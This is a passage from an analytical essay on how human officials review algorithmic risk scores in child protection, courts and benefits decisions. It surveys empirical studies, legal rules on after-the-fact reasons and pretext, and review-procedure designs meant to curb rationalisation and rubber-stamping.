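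The staff were also mistaken about parts of how the tool worked, or at least more certain than the evidence allowed. One caseworker said that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. But the county reported that, for 45 per cent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. Benefit claimants may still score higher for other reasons, such as more extensive health records. An official can therefore correct a score in the right direction for a partly wrong reason.

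### Three Dutch experiments

Field studies cannot easily separate the influence of an algorithm from the influence of advice in general. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tried to do this in three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. They gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other information about the case, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias should have led participants to follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but they did not do so in any of the three experiments.

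This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison measures whether people trust an algorithm more than they would trust a person. Someone who deferred too readily to both would show no difference. A reviewer who relies on a score instead of reading the file is still neglecting her job, even if she would have relied on a colleague's note in the same way.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, and again whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. They were using judgment of a sort, but prejudice influenced which advice they followed. A reviewer who did this could justify each decision by citing the score when it fitted the stereotype and the rest of the file when it did not.

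The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for the same officials years later. All the participants also knew that the cases were invented, and they faced no workload or consequences.

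### Field studies of 2025 and 2026

A larger Colorado trial suggests that a score can improve decisions even when officials do not follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection teams access to a risk score for some families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The teams heard the caller's account first, then usually looked up the score, then discussed the case. With access to the score, they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

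The children nevertheless seem to have fared better. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower in the group with scores, though chance alone could plausibly explain that result (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom the teams chose not to investigate also had somewhat fewer of these visits when the score was available, which suggests that the teams had become better at deciding which children not to investigate.

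Grimon and Mills found a possible explanation in the teams' notes. When a score was available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was similar for words that distinguished new events from old ones. The score summarised the family's history, so the teams may have been able to focus more on what had changed.

This complicates both the Douglas County result and the idea of an operative reason. In this trial the relationship between scores and decisions was flat, yet the decisions apparently improved, so a flat relationship does not prove that the scores had no influence. If a score leads a team to ask who has custody, and the answer persuades the team to investigate, then custody is a true reason for the decision. The team would be right to write it down, even though it might never have asked without the score. This differs from rationalisation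 because a different answer could have led the team to decide otherwise.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. Teams that saw its scores did better than a generous estimate for the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that human review kept children safer than automation would have. The evidence that people were fairer than the algorithm is somewhat stronger. Using the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff without the tool investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

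In another trial, officials clearly responded to the scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors in the treatment group saw a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Child-protection staff therefore do not always resist algorithms. The scores seem to have influenced these supervisors mainly where the predicted risk was greatest, which is roughly how a sensible reviewer would use them, but an overly deferential reviewer with an accurate tool would do the same.

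Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found less encouraging results in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so she is not a neutral observer. The score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals but not of higher-risk ones, and its influence faded over time even though staff consulted it more often. The researchers calculated that a policy based on the tool's predictions would have done better on average than the staff. However, the tool did not take the current allegation into account, and state law requires staff to act on that. Unreliable records of when meetings took place also make the study's causal claims less secure than those of a randomised trial.

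The tool sorted scores into coloured categories, and the researchers compared referrals just above and just below each boundary, which should have been nearly identical. Referrals just inside red, the highest category, were more likely to lead to an investigation than those just below it in orange. The effect was modest, and there was an unexpected effect in the opposite direction at the lowest boundary, so some of this may be noise. But if the colour did influence staff, they are unlikely to have given it as a reason, since they could cite the facts of the referral instead.

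### Independence and sound judgment

An official who departs from an algorithm's score has not rubber-stamped it, but she may still be wrong. Suppose that a reviewer and an algorithm judge the same 1,000 cases, that each gets 200 wrong, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 320 cases, and each will be right in 160 of those. The reviewer will make 200 errors whether she always keeps her own view or always accepts the algorithm's. If she instead investigates every disagreement and finds the right answer, she will make only 40 errors, in the cases that both got wrong.

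On this view, an independent reviewer is useful mainly because her disagreements with the algorithm show what needs a second look. The Douglas County teams lost much of that benefit by explaining the disagreements away. The rules did not allow them to postpone a decision, but they could have reopened the discussion, as they did over the lacerations.

Whether the people in these studies judged better than the algorithm also depends on what counts as a correct decision. If a correct decision is one that matches later referrals and removals from home, the tool used in Allegheny County would have been correct 51 per cent of the time on its own, and the staff using it were correct 46.5 per cent of the time. The tool's designers trained it to predict those events, but the staff thought them poor measures of abuse, because a second referral may come from a vengeful ex-partner and a teenager may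 enter care after a family quarrel. The staff were looking for immediate danger, such as a home without food. This is a serious objection to the comparison, but it leaves no measure of how well the staff identified such danger.

Studies of judges give more reason for concern. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a Kentucky tool meant to increase pretrial releases. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and releases did not increase overall. In Virginia, a sentencing tool would have led to longer sentences for young people, but judges prevented some of this by departing from its recommendations. Virginia's judges also showed the racial bias that Green described, however, so their discretion harmed another group.

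Judges may also notice errors mainly when correcting them leads to an outcome they already favour. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. In both places, an auditor who counted only the errors that people caught would have overrated their review.

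Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes field evidence in which judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but this figure does not measure the quality of their decisions. One study of 62 judges compared their performance with the algorithm's and found that some of them did better. These judges seemed better at identifying which additional facts mattered.

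The judges who did worse than the algorithm were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct before trial. A judge who gave the address as her reason might be reporting her thinking accurately. She would have looked at the file, disagreed with the algorithm and named a specific fact about the defendant, but her reason for jailing him would still be poor.

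## The view that reasons written afterwards can still justify a decision

Some lawyers and philosophers think it matters little how an official reached a decision. They point out that a judge who jails a defendant because of an out-of-state address may describe her thinking honestly and still have a poor reason, and that an official may give a good reason that played no part in her thinking. On their view, the law requires officials to give reasons so that other people can test the decision, so a rationalised refusal should be judged only by the reason given in the refusal letter.

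### Deciding and justifying

Judges have long admitted that they sometimes decide first and work out their reasons afterwards. Hutcheson (1929), who had been a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven years, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* that in a hard case he went through all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He set out the reasoning later, in the written opinion. In one patent case he told the lawyers that he would wait to see whether the device struck him as a real invention. It did, and he wrote an opinion to support the hunch. Both sides accepted the result, one lawyer because he thought the hunch was right and the other because the legal reasoning impressed him.

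Hutcheson thought good judges ought to decide hard cases this way. He had also known judges who made very sound decisions but explained them so badly that higher courts hardly ever upheld them for the reasons given.

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom separated how a judge reaches a conclusion, which he called discovery, from the process of showing that the conclusion is justified. According to Silveira's *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (2014), Wasserstrom wanted to settle a dispute between formalists, who saw legal reasoning as deduction from rules, and realists, who studied what judges actually do. He thought the two sides were describing different processes. His example was a scientist who writes a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces a vaccine against cancer. The method is absurd, but the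 vaccine might still work, and only a trial could show whether it does.

Other legal philosophers have taken a similar view. According to Silveira, Joseph Raz held that people need only do what a rule requires, whether because the rule influenced them or by chance.

Wasserstrom expected a judge to test a conclusion before acting on it, so he would not accept just any story as a justification. The conclusion must be able to fail the test, as most of the formulas in the hat would fail a trial. A reviewer does roughly what he recommended if she decides to refuse a rent claim when she sees the flag, then looks for a ground, finds none and pays the claim.

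Hutcheson, however, had his hunches after studying the evidence, whereas the reviewer gets hers from a score before she opens the file. He also contrasted the judge, who follows a hunch wherever it leads, with the lawyer, who wants to win and keeps only the hunches that help. A reviewer who searches the papers for something to support a flag is behaving like the lawyer. One-sided argument does less harm in a courtroom, where an opponent answers it and somebody else decides, than in a benefits office, where nobody argues for the claimant before the reviewer signs.

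Silveira also argues that a correct conclusion can be unjustified, as when someone concludes from a coin toss that it is raining and happens to be right. Silveira thinks lawyers overlook this when they treat a decision as justified merely because it accords with the law. A defender of reasons written afterwards could answer that the reviewer, unlike the coin-tosser, has read the documents by the time she signs. That answer is fair only if the documents could still have changed her mind, because otherwise she is not using them to decide.

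### The administrative Turing test

Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt applied a similar distinction to algorithms in *What's in the Box?* (2021). Their example is a Danish law that compensates parents for earnings they lose by caring for a seriously ill child at home. If a municipality refuses because the illness is not "serious", it must tell the parent which law it applied, which facts mattered and how the two connect. Nobody expects it to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain. They argued that it need not explain an algorithm's mathematics either, because the parent's protection comes from being able to challenge the decision on its legal basis.

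Slosser and Olsen (2025) put the point more strongly in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. They wrote that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that what motivated the official may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision in law.

The laws discussed in the 2021 chapter seem to require more than this. Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful. In Germany, an agency must outline the main reasons that "gave rise to" the decision, and EU institutions must state the considerations that "determined" it. One can read "truthful" as only prohibiting misstatements of fact or law, but the German and EU wording sounds much more like a requirement to give the reasons that actually led to the decision.

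The chapter proposes an "administrative Turing test" to keep explanations up to the existing standard. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine could be said to think if a judge who typed questions to it and to a person could not tell which was which. In the administrative version, an official and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, without knowing who wrote which draft, chooses the more convincing one, finalises it and signs it. The agency then adds the signed decision to the algorithm's training data.

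Olsen and colleagues suggest that this arrangement could expose rubber-stamping, because the agency can compare human and machine decisions, and may also ease the worry about retrospective justification. It has advantages over showing a reviewer a bare score of 87, because the senior official reads the arguments before she chooses and cannot favour a draft just because a machine wrote it. When the drafts disagree, she knows the case needs a closer look.

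But she may still choose a draft because she likes its conclusion or its style. The signed decision would then present reasons as her own when she neither wrote them nor was persuaded by them. The draft's author, whether a person or a machine, could also have settled on an answer before writing the reasons. If both drafts make the same mistake, she may take their agreement as confirmation. And because the algorithm learns from the winning drafts, it could become better at persuading senior officials without becoming better at deciding cases.

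The test also saves no drafting time, because a person still has to draft every decision. The chapter's other proposal, in which the agency randomly assigns each case to either a human or an algorithm for drafting, would save time, but no case would have two drafts to compare. As a compromise, an agency could produce both drafts for only a sample of cases.

*Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser, 2022) describes three limits of the test. The test suits routine decisions that officials make on paper with many earlier cases to draw on, and less clearly suits harder ones. People may distrust a standard explanation from a machine even if they would accept the same words from a person. Agencies that only have to match their current explanations may also have little reason to write better ones.

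### Good reasons for either outcome

Justification works as a test only if bad decisions tend to fail it. When an official has wide discretion, many bad decisions will pass because she can find respectable grounds for either outcome. Hutcheson described judges who settle on a result and then search for a legal category to support it, and he admitted that sometimes a judge must almost invent one.

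Suppose that 100 of 300 flagged claims are unfounded, and that a reviewer may refuse any claim containing a discrepancy she considers serious. If she looks for one, she finds it in 90 of the unfounded claims and in 130 of the 200 honest ones. She refuses 220 claims, each with a plausible reason in the file, and 130 of those refusals are wrong. Now suppose that she may refuse a claim only if the claimant's income is above a fixed limit. The payslips show an income above the limit in 95 of the unfounded claims and, because of employers' mistakes, in 4 of the honest ones. She refuses 99 claims, and only 4 of those refusals are wrong, even if she had decided to refuse every claim because of the flag before she checked the payslips.

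Rationalisation does much less damage where the rule is strict and the evidence is clear, but agencies tend to keep human reviewers for the other cases, where they want someone to exercise judgment.

Defenders of the distinction between deciding and justifying can reply with a test from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who argued that a judge choosing between two legally possible rulings should assess each as a rule for all similar cases. By that standard, the reviewer who refuses a claim because of a mismatched address must be willing to see the agency refuse every claim with one. Her reason fails the test because the agency routinely pays such claims.

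This is a good reply, and it does not depend on knowing what she was thinking. But it does require someone to compare the refusal with other files. A claimant who has only his own letter can't do that, and an official who sees one appeal at a time is unlikely to.

### A ground the claimant cannot contest

The claimant refused over his address can correct his bank statement, but he cannot contest a score that nobody has told him about. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) gives grounds for thinking that this wrongs him even if the refusal is correct. Giving reasons helps outsiders find mistakes and bias, and it lets an official show how she carried out her legal duty in the particular case. It also treats the person as someone who can understand the decision and answer it.

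They imagine an administrator who turns down a request for benefits and, when the applicant asks why, explains only how she got her job and what she does to avoid bias. Her account may be thorough, but the applicant still doesn't know why she refused him. A rationalised letter looks far better because it discusses the applicant's documents, but it leaves him equally ignorant of what led to the refusal.

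Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, meaning the considerations that an official acted on, believing they supported the decision. They make this argument to distinguish human decision-makers from algorithms whose predictions nobody can understand. They accept that people sometimes give false reasons without knowing it, but treat this as an ordinary mistake because they think people usually know what moved them. If reviewers often rationalise, that assumption is unsafe for the officials who are supposed to make algorithmic decisions understandable.

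Slosser and Olsen reply that an official speaks for an institution, so when she is asked to elaborate on a decision, she should reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out her own. This is partly right, since the claimant wants to know the agency's case against him, not the reviewer's private thoughts. But if the agency pays unflagged claims with a mismatched address and refuses flagged ones, then as an institution it is acting on the flag, whatever each reviewer believes. The letter about his address is therefore less accurate as an account of the agency's reasons than as an account of the reviewer's.

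A more practical reply is that the claimant can appeal. A tribunal that can decide the claim afresh will examine the tenancy agreement and the bank statement itself, and if it orders payment, how the reviewer reached her decision no longer matters to the claimant. This protects people who appeal to such a tribunal. An appeal helps less when a court can only send the case back to the agency, where the next reviewer will see the same score of 87. It also doesn't help with his next claim if the score is still based on another department's mistake.

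### A biased choice of whom to examine

Even a true and sufficient reason for refusing a claim can leave out why that claim was examined. Suppose that 1,000 people in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south each submit a claim, and that 100 claims from each area have a serious defect. An algorithm selects 600 northern claims and 200 southern ones for close examination, and a tenth of those selected from each area are defective. If reviewers find every defect in the claims they examine, they will refuse 60 people in the north and 20 in the south. Each refusal letter contains a good reason, and none of the 80 people could win an appeal by disputing it. Yet a northerner with a defective claim was three times as likely to be refused as a southerner with an equally defective one.

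Public bodies use algorithms in this way. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's examples include the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which has used one to choose which claims to investigate under universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The reviewers who handle those claims may be careful and fair yet never see the claims that the algorithm passed over.

Rationalisation makes the inequality worse, because reviewers who look for faults in flagged claims will also refuse honest northerners more often than honest southerners. If the algorithm is then trained on those refusals, it may flag even more northern claims.

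Defenders of this view answer that choosing whom to examine is also a decision, and that the agency should justify it separately. Sarid and Ben-Zvi allow that an agency can sometimes do this by explaining an algorithm's design, such as the expected effects and possible biases of one that selects people for tax audits. If the agency published such an explanation, with figures for each area, northerners would have something to dispute. The answer is sound, but accepting it means accepting that even good reasons in individual cases are not enough.

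### How courts treat late reasons

Courts in the United States and England do not let a public body defend a decision with whatever good reason it finds later. The leading American case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company bought about 8 per cent of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it would not let the managers convert those shares into shares in the new company, as other holders could. It made them give the shares up at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It said it was applying principles the courts had already established.

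The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The Commission then argued that its experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule for managers. The Court accepted that the Commission had wide power to set standards of fairness, but refused to uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not used when making it. Congress had entrusted this judgment to the Commission, so a court could not make it instead.

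Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that American courts are more forgiving when they review decisions that agencies didn't make. They regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. A good reason found later can therefore justify upholding a judge's decision, the kind Wasserstrom was writing about, but not an agency's.

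The *Chenery* rule allows an agency to reach the same result again for new reasons, as long as it adopts those reasons itself in a new decision. When the case went back to the Commission, it made the same order for new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947. The rule did not depend on whether the Commission had reconsidered with an open mind or had known from the start what it would decide.

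*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a programme that protected from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended it on the ground that it was unlawful. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor defended the decision in a 2018 memorandum that added new policy reasons. The Supreme Court disregarded the new reasons because the department had chosen to defend its original decision when it could have made a new one. The Court found the original reasons insufficient. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the rule keeps agencies accountable, lets people respond to the reasons an agency actually gave, and gives them some assurance that those reasons are more than convenient arguments for a lawsuit.

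The main English authority is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996). A man who had moved from Greece with his family asked a London council for housing as a homeless person and said that relatives had harassed them in Greece. The council refused, saying in its letter that he could reasonably have stayed in his home there. After he went to court, the official who had made the decision swore that the true reason was that he had not been satisfied that the harassment took place. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this and quashed the refusal. It held that officials may later clarify their reasons, and in exceptional cases correct or add to them, but should not fundamentally change them. People need to know why they lost, and the court thought that allowing replacement reasons would encourage careless decisions.

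In *Ermakov*, the court excluded a reason that may well have been the real one, since the official swore that it was. It held the council to the reason stated in its letter, which by the official's account had not decided the case. This partly supports the view that reasons exist to expose a decision to challenge, because the ruling protected the applicant's ability to rely on the letter and did not try to establish what the official had really thought. The ruling does not support the idea that a good reason can justify a decision no matter when someone finds it.

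In the English case *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court said that judges should consider whether later reasons are consistent with the earlier ones, whether they were the decision-makers' actual reasons at the time, and whether there is a real risk that somebody composed them afterwards to support the decision. In *Caroopen* (2016), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal distinguished a letter that adds reasons for an old decision from one that reconsiders the case and makes a new decision, much as the American court did in *Regents*.

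### The timing gap

All these rules distinguish reasons found before the official decision from reasons found after it. A reviewer who rationalises finds her reason before that decision, so in law it counts as a reason given at the time. The rent claim illustrates the distinction.

| When the ground first appears | Example | Do the rules on late reasons exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviewer sees the recommendation | She reads the papers and doubts the address | No |
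| After the recommendation but before the decision | She sees the 87, decides to refuse and then finds the mismatch | No |
| After the decision letter | The agency tells a court that the claimant's income was also too high | Usually |
| In a fresh decision | The agency reconsiders and refuses because of his income | No, the court reviews the new decision |

Rationalisation by a reviewer normally falls in the second row. *What's in the Box?* treats a decision as made when the agency issues it to the recipient, but recognises that algorithms make the true moment harder to identify. Similarly, in *Chenery* the Supreme Court judged the Commission's order by the grounds recorded for it. In the rent case, the record gives the mismatch as the ground for refusal and is dated before the letter. The judge in *Nash* was worried about reasons composed to support a decision already taken. This reviewer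 composed such reasons, though she had taken the decision in her head.

The rationale in *Chenery* covers more cases than the rule does. If a legislature entrusts a judgment to an official and a score in effect makes it for her, she has not exercised that judgment. A court that applied this rationale would object to her decision for the same reason it would object to an order that only a lawyer's later argument could support.

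But courts could hardly move the cutoff for reasons back to the moment when she made up her mind, because they cannot observe that moment and she may not know when it was. Officials often form first impressions and then check them. A rule against every ground found after a first impression would exclude grounds found by Hutcheson and by any careful reviewer who suspects a problem, looks for evidence and would have dropped the suspicion if she had found none.

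Australian courts have looked more directly at whether anyone thought about the case. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) reports that they treat a human mental process as a criterion of a valid decision. Huggins also cites the argument that, under Australian statutes requiring reasons, the reasons must come from the person who exercised the power and not from a lawyer or a public-relations expert. These requirements can expose a letter that no official considered. The reviewer in the rent case would meet both, because she thought about the file for twenty minutes and wrote the reasons herself.

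### The rule against pretext

The rule against pretext looks more promising, because it can apply to a reason that an agency gave from the start. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Commerce Secretary said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The evidence showed that the Commerce Department had gone to great lengths to obtain that request. The Court sent the decision back because the explanation did not match what had happened. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) summarised the ruling as finding the rationale reasonable and reasonably explained but contrived.

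This contradicts the view that only the quality of the reasons matters. Roberts explained, as quoted by Courthouse News, that the law requires "genuine justifications" which courts and the public can scrutinise, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat its purpose. Sarid and Ben-Zvi rely on the case for the same point, because the Court examined the Secretary's motives and did not ask whether an objectively good reason existed.

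A claimant would still find the rule hard to use against a reviewer who rationalises. The challengers in the census case had an unusually large record of what officials had done before the announcement, and Roberts said that courts should rarely review a record like it. American courts ordinarily look beyond an agency's official record only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", a standard quoted by Sarid and Ben-Zvi. In the rent case there would be no emails in which the reviewer asks a colleague to supply a pretext. A computer log might show that she opened the score before the bank statement, but an honest reviewer could have opened them in the same order.

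She also did not contrive anything, at least in the usual sense. If a court questioned her, she would say, and believe, that the mismatch persuaded her. The Commerce Department's officials, by contrast, had looked for another agency to make the request.

Mixed reasons pose another problem. In a passage that LexisNexis (2019) reproduced, the Court contrasted the census decision with "a typical case in which an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons". The Secretary had given only one reason, and it appeared to be false. If the reviewer gave some weight to the mismatch but more to the score, a court could treat her decision as a typical case and let the refusal stand.

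Even a claimant who proved pretext might gain little, because the usual remedy is a new decision. When the government dropped the citizenship question from the 2020 census after the ruling, it was already short of time to print the forms. A benefits agency would have time to refuse the claim again and explain the refusal better.

The rule might work better against an agency's practice than against one reviewer. Suppose the agency's own figures showed that, among claims with a mismatched address, it paid nine in ten unflagged claims and refused nine in ten flagged ones, while every refusal letter mentioned only the address. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a court would again have an explanation that did not match the evidence, and it would not need to decide what any one reviewer had been thinking. It would still have to decide whether an explanation can be contrived when the officials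 who gave it believed it.

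## The view that the review procedure decides the matter

Rules on late reasons and pretext help only after someone has challenged a decision. Another approach starts earlier, with what the official sees first, what she has to write and who checks her work. On this view, rationalisation results mostly from how an agency organises review. Douglas County's teams discussed each referral before they opened the score, whereas IPIC asks caseworkers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. These two arrangements probably differ in how truthfully the files record officials' reasons.

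Besides an early judgment, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists giving reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. Researchers mostly judge such measures by *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. Most of the experiments recorded what people decided but did not check whether their reasons were true, so they provide only indirect evidence about rationalisation.

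### Judging before seeing the recommendation

When reviewers judge first, they read the documents and record a provisional decision with their grounds before opening the recommendation. Software can enforce this order by hiding the recommendation until they have saved both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes such a procedure for accountants, who would also record their main evidence and how confident they are.

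This measure works mainly against sincere rationalisation, because the score cannot have prompted reasons that the reviewer wrote down before seeing it. It also leaves a record when the score changes her mind. Suppose the reviewer of the rent claim writes "pay, missing flat number unimportant", opens the score of 87, and then refuses the claim because of the missing flat number. Anyone who reads both entries can see that the missing flat number alone had not persuaded her to refuse. She may have had good grounds for relying on the score, but she can't say she would have refused the claim without it.

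Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to choose a substitute for the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button, depending on the design. The researchers called these three designs *cognitive forcing*, because they interrupt quick acceptance and push people to think.

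When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary displays followed it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People without any AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, which suggests that any interruption may help as much as judging before seeing the AI's answer. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

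It is unclear how well this applies to official decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Predicting violence is much closer to an official's work than choosing ingredients is. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs, including one that asked reflective questions, and found that users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

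An agency may have to hide the flag as well as the score. If only flagged claims reach a reviewer, she knows that each one was flagged before she opens the file. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims and pay staff to read files that it would otherwise have approved automatically.

### When the first opinion sticks

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the algorithm's output may then defend that judgment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs, along with an AI's findings. Some saw the findings with the X-ray, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with their diagnosis, they rarely revised it and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first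 took no extra time, but it seems to have made the radiologists more resistant to the AI in general without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found similar resistance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. People switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

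Confidence may make people less willing to change their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after the researchers allowed for whether the AI was right. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small.

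How much this resistance matters depends on the quality of the algorithm. The AI in Berger's datasets was right 77 per cent of the time, so people lost more by ignoring good advice than they gained by ignoring bad advice. With a poor tool, a stubborn reviewer would be more useful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether recording a first estimate reduces harmful reliance or only strengthens a mistaken first view. A reviewer who no longer invents reasons for the score may instead invent reasons for her own first answer. An agency could deal with this by having somebody else settle disagreements between the reviewer and the algorithm.

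### A second reviewer who has not seen the score

A blind second reviewer decides the case from the documents, without seeing the algorithm's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, so she has no need to justify either. Her decisions can reveal grounds for refusal that look serious only to someone who knows the algorithm flagged the claim. If blind reviewers regularly pay claims that their colleagues refused over a missing flat number, the missing number probably didn't cause the refusals.

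Berger and colleagues tested a version of this in a simulation, not in a workplace, by combining answers that people had already given. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has also worked without the AI's advice, decides. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than a single person who received the AI's advice.

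The earlier example shows why this can work. The reviewer and the algorithm each get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. They share 40 of those errors and disagree about 320 cases. If an equally accurate second reviewer settles the disagreements, she will get 64 of them wrong, which together with the 40 shared errors leaves 104.

In practice the errors are related, because a case that misleads an algorithm often misleads people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against the AI only 47 per cent of the time. As a result, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary AI advice when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was usually right. An agency that adopted it could therefore make fewer mistakes in total but give less protection to the people the algorithm had wrongly flagged.

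Second reviews are also expensive. In these datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in about a fifth to a half of cases. An agency whose first reviewers can see the score would also need to send for blind review some cases where the reviewer and the algorithm agree, since a reviewer who rationalises in favour of the algorithm will agree with it.

### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

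If only rejections need a reason, a tired reviewer can save work by accepting. Requiring a reason for both decisions removes that incentive, which mainly helps prevent rubber-stamping. Some designers create the imbalance deliberately. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated system for psychologists, one click confirms the AI's recommendation, but an override needs a short attestation, which is meant to discourage impulsive changes.

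In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people review an AI's answers differently when rejecting one takes more work than accepting it. The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, and some had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others, but they also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A cash bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect.

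The unchanged average would be less reassuring for a benefits agency. If the algorithm mostly recommends refusals, a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation harms an honest claimant, while one who rejects a right recommendation costs the agency money. Wrong refusals could then increase even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

Requiring written reasons for both accepting and rejecting advice improved decisions in one experiment. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of their own writing. Four were sound and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each choice accepted 41 per cent. Acceptance of sound suggestions did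 not fall. However, among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time rose from about two minutes to five.

Many of the students' reasons were uninformative, but having to write them apparently improved the students' choices. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote vague approval, such as "worth adding", and some repeated the benefits described in the AI's suggestions. Some students gave the same reason each time they rejected a flawed suggestion. The experiment compared requiring reasons for both acceptances and rejections with requiring none, so it does not show how much an agency that already requires reasons for rejections would gain by also requiring them for acceptances.

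A reviewer who sees only a score has no explanation to repeat, so if she must justify accepting it, she may search the file for a reason. The agency would then have replaced rubber-stamping with rationalisation. It could reduce the pressure to rationalise by accepting "I relied on the score" as a reason, provided that she explains why the score deserved weight in that case. If the agency passed this reason on, the claimant would know there was a score to question.

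### Time and the power to override

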